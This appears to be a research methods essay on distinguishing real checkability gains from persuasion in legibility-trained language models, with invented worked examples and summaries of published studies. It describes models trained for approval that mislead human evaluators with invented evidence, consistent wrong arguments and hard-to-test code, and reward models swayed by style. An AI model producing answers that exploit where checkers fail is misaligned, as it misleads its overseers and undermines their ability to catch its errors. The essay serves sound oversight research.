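All four baselines depend on a measure of style that doesn't also measure checkability. The scoring guide in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), written to detect models trained on another model's output, lists features to compare: opening and closing phrases, the order of information, tone, common vocabulary, lists versus paragraphs, numbering, and fixed sentence templates. An experimenter can set a ceiling by comparing two answers from the same model, as Gudibande and colleagues did. If the trained model's answers to the same problem agree on layout only 83% of the time, the baseline can't reasonably be expected to match them 95% of the time.

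An automatic measure can cover more answers. *DRESSing Up LLM* (2025) trains a classifier on examples of a target style and of ordinary writing, then reports the share of new responses it assigns to the target style. It separately checks that the meaning is preserved. A high score shows that the baseline has some recognisable features of the style, but two models could both score highly and still differ in ways that matter to readers. A stricter test is to train a classifier to distinguish the baseline's answers from the legibility-trained model's, as Kirchner and colleagues did for helpful and sneaky solutions. The baseline passes if the classifier's accuracy is near chance.

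The style-only classifier must not have access to the content. If the trained model writes "168 − 38 = 130" where the baseline writes "subtract the art room's share", the classifier can easily separate them, but this is the difference the experiment is meant to test. Replacing equations, numbers and names with neutral markers before training the classifier removes some, but not all, of this information.

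Another option is a numerical representation of text that captures style and ignores subject matter. *StyleDistance* (2024) tests whether such representations rate a sample as more similar to a text that shares its style than to one that shares its content. For politeness, two earlier representations did so 18% and 53% of the time. The paper's own representation always did, but it had been trained on these same style features. Before relying on it for mathematical solutions, an experimenter should test whether it gives the same score to solutions that differ only in whether they state their intermediate results.

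### Crossing content and style

A baseline gives one comparison. A crossed design gives more information by pairing the content of each model's answers with each model's style. In the pencil problem, suppose that the starting model names its operations without giving their results, in a paragraph, and that the trained model gives the results in numbered lines. The original content in the trained style would then be:

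> 1. Find the number of pencils in the boxes.
>
> 2. Take away the art room's share.
>
> 3. Divide the rest by the number of classes. Each class gets 26.

The trained content in the original style would be:

> The 14 boxes of 12 hold 168 pencils. The art room takes 38, leaving 130, and sharing these among 5 classes gives 26 each.

Suppose that checkers judge right and wrong answers of all four kinds, in equal numbers, with these invented scores:

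| | Original style | Trained style |
|---|---|---|
| Original content | 70% | 74% |
| Trained content | 80% | 85% |

Changing only the style adds 4 points with the original content (74 − 70) and 5 with the trained content (85 − 80), so the average style effect is 4.5 points. Changing only the content adds 10 points in the original style (80 − 70) and 11 in the trained style (85 − 74), an average of 10.5. Together these account for the whole 15-point gain. The interaction is the amount by which the style effect depends on the content:

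(85 − 80) − (74 − 70) = 1 point.

The new style helps an estimated 1 point more when the answer contains steps worth displaying, but an interaction this small is hard to measure. With 1,000 independent judgements in each cell, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, so an estimate of 1 point could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 28,000 judgements per cell. The average style effect is much easier to measure, with a standard error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 per cell.

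The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If checkers have no acceptance bias, the four scores correspond to d′ values of 1.05, 1.29, 1.68 and 2.07. The style effect is then 0.24 with the original content and 0.39 with the trained content, which is proportionally a much larger difference than that between 4 and 5 points.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models with a large design that crosses style with correctness instead of with training. For each of about 1,300 prompts, it includes a right and a wrong answer, each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. A reward model scores every right answer against every wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

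| Reward model | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of nearly 40 models, yet it scored below chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. SOLAR tended to favor plainer answers. Most of the effect looks like a preference for certain formats, because moving the elaborate style from the right answer to the wrong one would not have changed accuracy so much if style only helped these models judge the content. Comparing accuracy across the three same-style pairings would test whether a format also helps the models tell right from wrong, but the middle column averages those pairings together.

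Liu and colleagues made the concise answers by having GPT-4o summarise the detailed ones, which shortened correct answers to mathematical problems from about 500 tokens to 320. Some of these answers probably lost steps as well as padding, a weakness in the design that a legibility study would have to avoid.

More recently, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the proofs in their test set in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article. They compared a base model with a verifier they had trained from it.

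| Style of proof | Base model's accuracy | Trained verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Mathematics forum | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Textbook | 65.2% | 68.5% |
| Research article | 65.0% | 67.5% |

They conclude that their verifier is robust to changes of style because it beat the base model every time. But its accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points, and its lead over the base model shrank from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3. Style may not explain all of this. Forum proofs assume more knowledge, so the rewriting may have removed steps. If Gemini also fixed or broke some proofs while their labels stayed the same, correct verdicts on those proofs would count as mistakes.

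### Rewriting twice

In a simple version of the crossed design, the answers on the main diagonal (70% and 85%) come straight from a model, while the other two kinds have been through a rewriting model, so any quirks of the rewriting model affect only half of the cells. Reber and colleagues developed a correction for this while studying reward models. They rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewritten versions instead of comparing the original with the first rewrite.

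One test of double rewriting estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change the reward. Typos were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed its spelling and raised the score to −5.6, so a single rewrite made the vowel seem to lower the score. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. With more typos, the estimate from single rewriting moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to it. The method costs roughly $60 for 25,000 reviews.

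In a legibility study, the experimenter would rewrite a paragraph as numbered lines, rewrite those lines as a paragraph, and show checkers both rewrites. The proof that this works requires that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute.

Both assumptions are doubtful here. A model that rewrites a paragraph as numbered steps may fill a gap by adding "168 − 38 = 130". If the equation is still there after the steps are rewritten as a paragraph, both versions contain it and its effect mostly cancels. If the model drops it to make the paragraph flow, only the numbered version has it, and the experimenter will mistake its benefit for an effect of style. The effects may not be additive either, since an extra equation could help more on its own line than in the middle of a paragraph. Rewriting twice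 also doesn't protect the content effect, because steps added to the starting model's answers make them more like the trained model's, which shrinks the difference between the rows of the table. Experimenters should therefore still compare the steps in every version and calculate effects separately for right and wrong answers.

### Whether style and checkability can be separated

A critic could reject style-only baselines altogether because the features that make an answer checkable are often features of its style. Numbered steps are a layout choice that also helps a reader find the line containing a mistake, and stated intermediate results are both claims and a recognisable way of writing. Giving the baseline both features gives it much of what legibility training was supposed to teach, but if the experimenter withholds them, the baseline no longer shares the trained model's style.

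The definition of style helps separate it from content. The equation "14 × 12 = 168" is content because it is a claim, while the "1." in front of it is style because removing it changes no claim or step. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that, in practice too, a model can learn surface features such as step markers without learning the logical order that gives them a purpose. After training on shuffled solutions, their model began over 92% of its responses with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider, and its accuracy was no better than before training. However, no one tested how well readers could check these responses.

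Automatic judges cannot yet reliably separate real gains in checkability from changes in length, style and persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues examined a reward model that gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones on safety questions, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on mathematics and code.

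The definition doesn't deal with layout that really does help people check, such as the interactive graphs that helped readers locate wrong steps. A better reply to the critic is to classify features by their effects. A feature counts towards checkability if it raises the detection of errors and not merely the acceptance of answers. The experimenter adds it to right and wrong answers alike and measures the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). Applied to the four-point style effect in the crossed design, the test could come out in either of these ways:

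| | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 |
| Trained style, if it only persuades | 0.70 | 0.22 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Trained style, if it exposes errors | 0.50 | 0.02 | 74% | 2.05 |

If the results match the second row, the style effect is almost entirely persuasion. If they match the third row, numbered steps are part of checkability, and the style-only baseline measures how much checkability can be gained without legibility training. An experimenter who subtracted the baseline's score and called the remainder "real checkability" would then understate the benefit to readers. The remainder would still measure what legibility training adds beyond an easier way of producing the same format.

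This test can give different results for different kinds of error. Numbered lines make it easier to check one line at a time, which should expose bad arithmetic. They might also make a missing step or a misread question harder to notice, because every line looks complete. Suppose, for example, that numbering lowers the acceptance of arithmetic errors from 30% to 10% and raises the acceptance of omissions from 40% to 60%. The test would then show that numbering helps checking if most of the errors are arithmetic, but harms it if most are omissions.

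Readers might also detect more errors without checking anything. If a model tends to number its steps only when it has solved the problem, readers can learn to trust numbered answers, and both H and F will improve. The benefit disappears once the model numbers the steps in every answer. Adding a feature like this to right and wrong answers alike removes the cue within the experiment, but doesn't show whether the feature will remain useful when a model is rewarded for imitating it.

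Some features may also work only in combination. Suppose checkers score 70% with neither numbering nor intermediate results, 70% with either alone, and 85% with both. The averaging used above would credit each feature with 7.5 points, although neither helps by itself. The experiment can then show that the combination makes answers easier to check, but there is no correct way to divide the gain between style and content.

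## Comparisons with models trained to persuade

A style-only baseline shares the trained model's way of writing, so it can't detect persuasion that works through what an answer claims. A model can quote only the evidence that favours its answer, invent a statistic, or make its mistake at a point that checkers rarely examine. In the pencil problem, for example, the model that misread 38 as 28 and gave each class 28 pencils could add a last line to its working:

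> Check: 5 × 28 + 28 = 168, which matches the total.

A check that repeats the model's misreading of a question can't expose the error, but a reader who sees that the totals agree may not go back to the question. A baseline trained only to copy the model's layout and tone would not learn to add such checks. If checkers then accepted more of the trained model's answers than the baseline's, the experimenter would know that something besides style was responsible, but not whether it was checkability or persuasive content.

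### A control rewarded only for acceptance

A persuasion-only control is a model rewarded when a checker accepts its answers, whether or not they are right. It should have the same starting point, training problems, prompt, length limit and number of updates as the legibility-trained model. Kirchner and colleagues came close to such a control with iterative goodharting, although their verifier kept learning from known answers between rounds.

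These invented figures show what each explanation predicts for H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that checkers accept:

| | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Persuasion-only control | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Legibility-trained model, if its answers are only more persuasive | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Legibility-trained model, if its answers are only easier to check | 0.85 | 0.15 |
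| Legibility-trained model, if both are true | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Persuasion and checkability both raise H, so H can't distinguish between the explanations. The experimenter can make H equal by saving the control at several points in training and using the version whose right answers checkers accept as often as the legibility-trained model's, then compare the two models on F. In the last row, checkers reject 25 more of every 100 wrong answers from the legibility-trained model than from a control matched on H. A comparison with the starting model alone would suggest that training hadn't helped checkers catch errors, because F is the same before and after training.

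A model that learns to hide its mistakes raises F and may leave H unchanged, which lowers discrimination (d′). Persuasion therefore doesn't always act like a shift in acceptance bias, which would raise H and F together.

A reward for acceptance can also produce honest, checkable answers. If the checker catches most errors, the easiest way to win approval may be to get the answer right and show why. The experimenter therefore has to confirm that F is higher for the control than for the starting model. If it isn't, the control hasn't learned to persuade anyone of wrong answers, and a tie between it and the legibility-trained model is no evidence that legibility training merely persuades.

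### People judging models trained for approval

The main human evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that imitated human approval, and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the question-answering task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average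 of 34 per problem. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which model had written an answer.

Wen and colleagues trained with three rewards. For question answering, a "task-specific" reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a "general" one was trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how the evaluators checked programs, since in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

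Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a great deal:

| Reward | Change in share of answers accepted | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
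| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues' text doesn't give H, but the other figures imply how it changed. Let p be the share of answers that are right. The share accepted is pH + (1 − p)F, and the share of mistaken verdicts is p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F. If p stays constant, then

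p × (change in H) = ½ (change in share accepted − change in mistaken verdicts),

(1 − p) × (change in F) = ½ (change in share accepted + change in mistaken verdicts).

The models were right on about half of the questions and about 35% of the programming problems, which gives these rough estimates:

| Reward | Change in H | Change in F |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | −10 points | +22 points |
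| Question answering, general | +2 points | +17 points |
| Programming | 0 points | +22 points |

The changes in F differ a little from the earlier table because Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. In all three cases, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones. If a confident tone had made evaluators readier to accept any answer, they would probably have accepted more of both, so the pattern better fits errors that had become harder to see.

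The evaluators' comments support the same conclusion. Both the starting and the trained models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's sounded authoritative. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its wrong choice. In one programming problem, the starting model's program was structured clearly enough for an evaluator to see that it failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the starting model's, but its tangled control flow was hard to follow, so the evaluator resorted to writing three tests, all of which it passed.

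Less careful checking is another possible explanation, so Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' effort. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. For question answering, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence because any difference in effort could have been cut off by the time limit. Three minutes also allowed little checking, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

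The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators under the two question-answering rewards and for 90% under the programming reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The samples are still modest. To get enough comparable answers, Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions so that both models were right on half and both were wrong on the other half. The acceptance rates for wrong answers therefore come from about 100 questions per comparison. With only ten programming evaluators, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

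Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, using true correctness as the reward, and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. These models solved more problems than the starting models, and the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the approval rewards. This suggests that the approval rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors more convincing. But in question answering, this training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often chose "not sure", which counted as rejection. A model whose arguments convince nobody will have a low F even if its answers are hard to check. The programming result is more encouraging because evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

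### Bugs in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the released code and concluded that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic training setup. They report these problems:

- Neither question-answering reward model saw the passage. Each scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward truth.
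- The model in training usually saw only the opening of the passage, because the code cut off the rest. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.
- In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help to explain why evaluators found it hard to read.

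After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original question-answering training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The released starting model already chose "B" 88.5% of the time. A model that can't tell which answer is right can learn little from this training beyond how to defend a guess.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their appendix), whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model but hid the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the new prompt also mattered.

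Chandna and colleagues' rerun shows that this kind of training can make a model much more accurate when the information it needs is available, which undermines the claim that approval rises without any gain in correctness. But they had no people judge the corrected model's answers, so it is unclear whether people would accept more of its wrong ones. The model is still wrong 28% of the time, and its mistakes could be more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. That is plausible, but they tested for this exploitation by checking whether accuracy fell as the reward rose, and a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at once.

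Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, since people with little time can't check a long article either, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. Their paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice. The defence is also incomplete, because the human evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it.

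These bugs greatly weaken the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they matter less if it is used as a persuasion-only control, because a persuasion-only reward isn't supposed to depend on whether answers are correct. People who had the source text accepted many more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, and correcting the training code doesn't change how they judged those answers. The programming result is also less open to doubt than the others, since most problem descriptions were intact and nobody has rerun that experiment with the limits removed.

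A legibility study could reuse the design of the human evaluation: the same questions for each model, equal numbers of right and wrong answers, hidden authorship, records of effort, and a comparison model rewarded for true correctness. It would need to fix the training setup by giving the control the full problem and the same output limit as the legibility-trained model. Otherwise, the control's errors might be harder to catch because its code is cramped, which would make the legibility-trained model look better than it should.

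### One-sided advocacy and debate

An experimenter can also build a persuasion-only control by assigning the answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a "consultant" to argue for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in that answer. Because the experimenters choose the answers, training can't change the proportion that are right or make the remaining errors come from harder problems. But the wrong answers the model is made to defend may differ from its own honest mistakes.

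The questions again came from QuALITY, but the judge could see only the quotations that the models chose. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier studies. Before that training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so a one-sided advocate would have found it easy to persuade.

Training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, while the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. If accuracy was 68% throughout, its average over training, then H rose from 0.54 to 0.68 and F from 0.18 to 0.32, while d′ fell from 1.02 to 0.94 and acceptance bias (c) from 0.41 to 0. This change is almost entirely persuasion, since the judge became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The models in Wen and colleagues' study instead raised F with little or no rise in H, so a legibility study can't assume that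 every persuasive model will produce the same pattern.

Arnesen and colleagues compared the consultant with debate, in which two copies of a model, rewarded only for winning, defend opposite answers and can reply to each other. The study also included two fairer ways to use the consultant. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the experimenters combine the judge's verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over training. Questions are "easier" if an early version of the debating model chose to defend the right answer.

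| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy comes from showing the judge both sides, since double consultancy gains seven points with the same persuasion-trained model that single consultancy uses. That gain needn't mean that the arguments became easier to check, because choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone. Under the equal-variance assumptions behind d′, an unbiased judge who is 68% accurate on single answers should be about 75% accurate on pairs. A study that showed checkers two answers from the legibility-trained model but only one from the control could therefore find a similar gain even if the training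 had no benefit.

Comparing models before and after training in the same format gives better evidence. The judge's accuracy rose by four points during debate training, although the reward did not use known answers. Consultancy training produced no such gain. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words than before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. Of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% repeated its first. So a model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to supply evidence when an opponent may supply better evidence, and to repeat itself when there is no opponent. Replies to the other side seem to have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate after debates in which the debaters could not reply to each other.

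An ordinary version of GPT-4o, used as a second judge, ranked the debaters at different stages of training in almost the same order as the original judge (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. Any persuasion-only control could have the same problem, because a model trained against a small verifier may learn phrases that raise that verifier's score but don't persuade people. The legibility-trained model would then beat the control easily, and the experimenter might wrongly rule out persuasion as the explanation. People have to judge the control's wrong answers before it can serve as a standard for human persuasion.

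Arnesen and colleagues used a model as the judge rather than people, and its disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story. By contrast, someone checking a mathematical solution usually has the whole problem but can't follow or test all of the reasoning. Arnesen and colleagues note that earlier work found debate less helpful for reasoning tasks than for reading comprehension.

### How persuasive current models are

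The models in these experiments are now old, and most were small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation with either a model or a human persuader. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

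Much of the models' advantage on opinions seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, they did only as well as debaters who had practised against the AI. Those debaters still moved opinions by about ten points, so the limits reduced the models' persuasiveness without removing it. If the same holds for written solutions, a length-matched comparison would remove only part of the persuasive effect.

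The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Across kinds of persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Answers of equal length and similar tone can contain very different numbers of claims, which is another reason controls for length and style may miss persuasion.

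None of these results measures how well people check answers. The political positions and donations had no right answers, and nobody asked participants to find errors. The closest result is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This suggests that people notice few inaccuracies when they aren't looking for them, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for people who have been told to judge an answer.

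These results affect how strong a persuasion-only control needs to be. If the legibility-trained model is a current one, a control built from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters could be far less persuasive, and beating it would prove little. The control should be built from the same current model, and the experimenter should compare both the length of the two models' answers and the number of claims in them.

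## Checker confidence against checker accuracy

A comparison with a persuasion-only control can miss some persuasion if it records only verdicts. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer that they think is 55% likely to be right. If a more persuasive version raises that figure to 95%, the checker still accepts it, so the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) stay the same. But a checker who is 55% sure may ask a colleague before relying on the answer, while one who is 95% sure probably won't. Measuring confidence can show that checkers have become surer without becoming better at checking.

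### Two kinds of confidence

A checker's confidence can mean its confidence that an answer is right or its confidence in its verdict on the answer. Let p be the probability the checker assigns to the answer being right. If the checker accepts an answer whenever p is above 0.5, its confidence in the verdict is p after accepting and 1 − p after rejecting. A checker that is 90% sure an answer is wrong has a p of 0.10 and a verdict confidence of 0.90.

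The probability a checker assigns to an answer being correct (p) and its confidence in its own verdict can move in opposite directions when a wrong answer becomes more persuasive. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the checker still rejects the answer, but its verdict confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.55. If p then rises to 0.80, the checker accepts the wrong answer, and its verdict confidence returns to 0.80. Experimenters should therefore ask for p, because they can calculate verdict confidence from it. They should word the question carefully, since "How confident are you?" could refer to either measure.

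### Calibration, the confidence gap, the Brier score and ranking

Checkers are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. When a calibrated checker gives 100 answers a p of 0.8, about 80 of them are right. Steyvers and colleagues measure departures from this by sorting answers into bands according to p and calculating

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (n/N) × |mean p − share of answers that are right|,

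where n is the number of answers in the band and N is the total. Good calibration doesn't make a checker useful. If half the answers are right, a checker who gives every answer a p of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero and has told the user nothing.

The confidence gap is checkers' average confidence in their verdicts minus their accuracy. Checkers who are 80% sure on average and correct 65% of the time have a gap of 15 percentage points. Because the gap is an average, overconfidence on hard problems can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones.

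The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the checker's stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect checker scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones make the score worse, so it needs to appear beside a measure of discrimination.

The last measure is how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above mistaken ones. It is the probability that a random correct verdict comes with more confidence than a random mistaken one, counting ties as half. This differs from how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones among the answers being checked. A checker that is correct nine times out of ten but always 80% sure scores 0.5, the same as chance, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to send to an expert.

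### Surer but no better: a worked example

In this invented example, half the answers are right, and every checker states the mean probability for that kind of answer.

| | Mean p, right answers | Mean p, wrong answers | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.133 |
| After a persuasive change | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| After a real gain in checkability | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.043 |

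The first Brier score is ½ × (0.25² + 0.45²), because the checkers' probabilities are off by 0.25 on right answers and 0.45 on wrong ones. The persuasive change raises both probabilities by 0.13, which reduces the error on right answers but increases the already larger error on wrong ones. The score therefore gets worse, although the separation stays at 0.30.

All of that deterioration comes from overconfidence. Half the answers are right, so the average p should be 0.50, but it is 0.60 before training and 0.73 after the persuasive change. Subtracting the excess from every p gives 0.65 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones in both cases, with a Brier score of 0.123. After the real gain, the excess is only 0.05, and subtracting it gives 0.80 and 0.20, with a Brier score of 0.040.

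Verdict confidence alone would be misleading here because it rises in both cases, from an average of 0.65 before training to 0.73 after the persuasive change and 0.80 after the real gain. Before training, checkers reject the wrong answers because 0.45 is below one half, but after the persuasive change they accept them. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 50%, and the confidence gap goes from −35 to +23 points. With real checkers, whose statements vary, accuracy would fall less abruptly. A standard deviation of 0.2 around each mean would also add 0.04 to every Brier score in the table.

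Separation also has a weakness, because probabilities can't exceed 1. When checkers are already sure of the right answers, persuasion can raise p only for the wrong ones, which shrinks the separation even if the order of the answers stays the same. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem, so experimenters should report it as well.

### How to ask for confidence

In the most informative design, the checker estimates p, the probability that the answer is correct, first after seeing only the problem and the final answer, and again after reading the explanation. When the answer is wrong, an explanation that exposes the error should lower p, and a persuasive one should raise it. The experimenter can then compare the size of these changes between the trained model and the control.

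Checkers who are asked for p twice may keep their second figure close to their first to seem consistent, so some should give p only at the end. Alternatively, a separate group can judge the bare answers, though differences between people then add noise.

Payment matters too, because checkers may exaggerate if exaggeration pays. Under a proper scoring rule, a checker earns the most on average by stating its true belief. The Brier score provides one. Suppose a checker believes that an answer has probability q of being right but states p. Its expected penalty is

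q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* shows what can happen without such a rule. Evaluators of computer programs chose a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues paid them as follows. The last column shows what the Brier rule would pay with the same maximum and minimum.

| Evaluator's response | Payment in the study | Payment under a Brier rule |
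|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully certain | $9 | $9.00 |
| Correct, 75% sure | $4 | $8.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $7.00 |
| Mistaken, 75% sure | $2 | $4.50 |
| Mistaken, fully certain | $1 | $1.00 |

Wen and colleagues' payment scheme for judging programs rewarded overconfidence. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by answering 50%. Under the Brier rule, the same answers would earn $5, $6.50 and $7. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn that the scheme is not a proper scoring rule and that readers should not treat the ratings as true probabilities. For question answering, they paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a mistaken one, which gave evaluators no reason to report their confidence accurately. Their finding that evaluators confidently accepted wrong answers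 after the models were trained for approval should therefore be read with some caution.

Even a proper scoring rule only weakly discourages small exaggerations. With the Brier payments above, a checker who is 90% sure loses eight cents on average by claiming certainty. Practice rounds with feedback may teach people the scale better, as long as the practice problems come from neither of the models under comparison.

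Experimenters should also record how long each judgement takes. If checkers become more confident and faster, the answers may be easier to verify, or the checkers may be examining them less carefully. Experimenters can tell which by measuring how accurately checkers judge wrong answers.

### Longer explanations and convincing wrong ones

The most direct evidence on checkers' confidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues. Their 301 participants each saw 40 answers from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that each was right. With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates had an area under the ROC curve of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the models had information about their likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

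In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Median lengths ranged from 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and from 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. A third version contained only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were least confident in answers with only this statement, more confident in those with short explanations, and most confident in those with long ones. But the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. This matches the persuasive change in the worked example, because the extra text raised p without improving the separation. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who thought they knew the subject were no better calibrated than others.

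Explanations can also persuade people without making them especially confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 80 people judged claims written to be hard to verify. Each person was assigned to one of five groups and saw 20 claims, half of them true. One group received no help, another received ten Wikipedia passages, and a third received an explanation from ChatGPT.

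| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

Wrong explanations left people less accurate than no help. Yet people who read the explanations reported less confidence in their verdicts than people who read the passages, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. An experimenter who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations were less persuasive than the passages.

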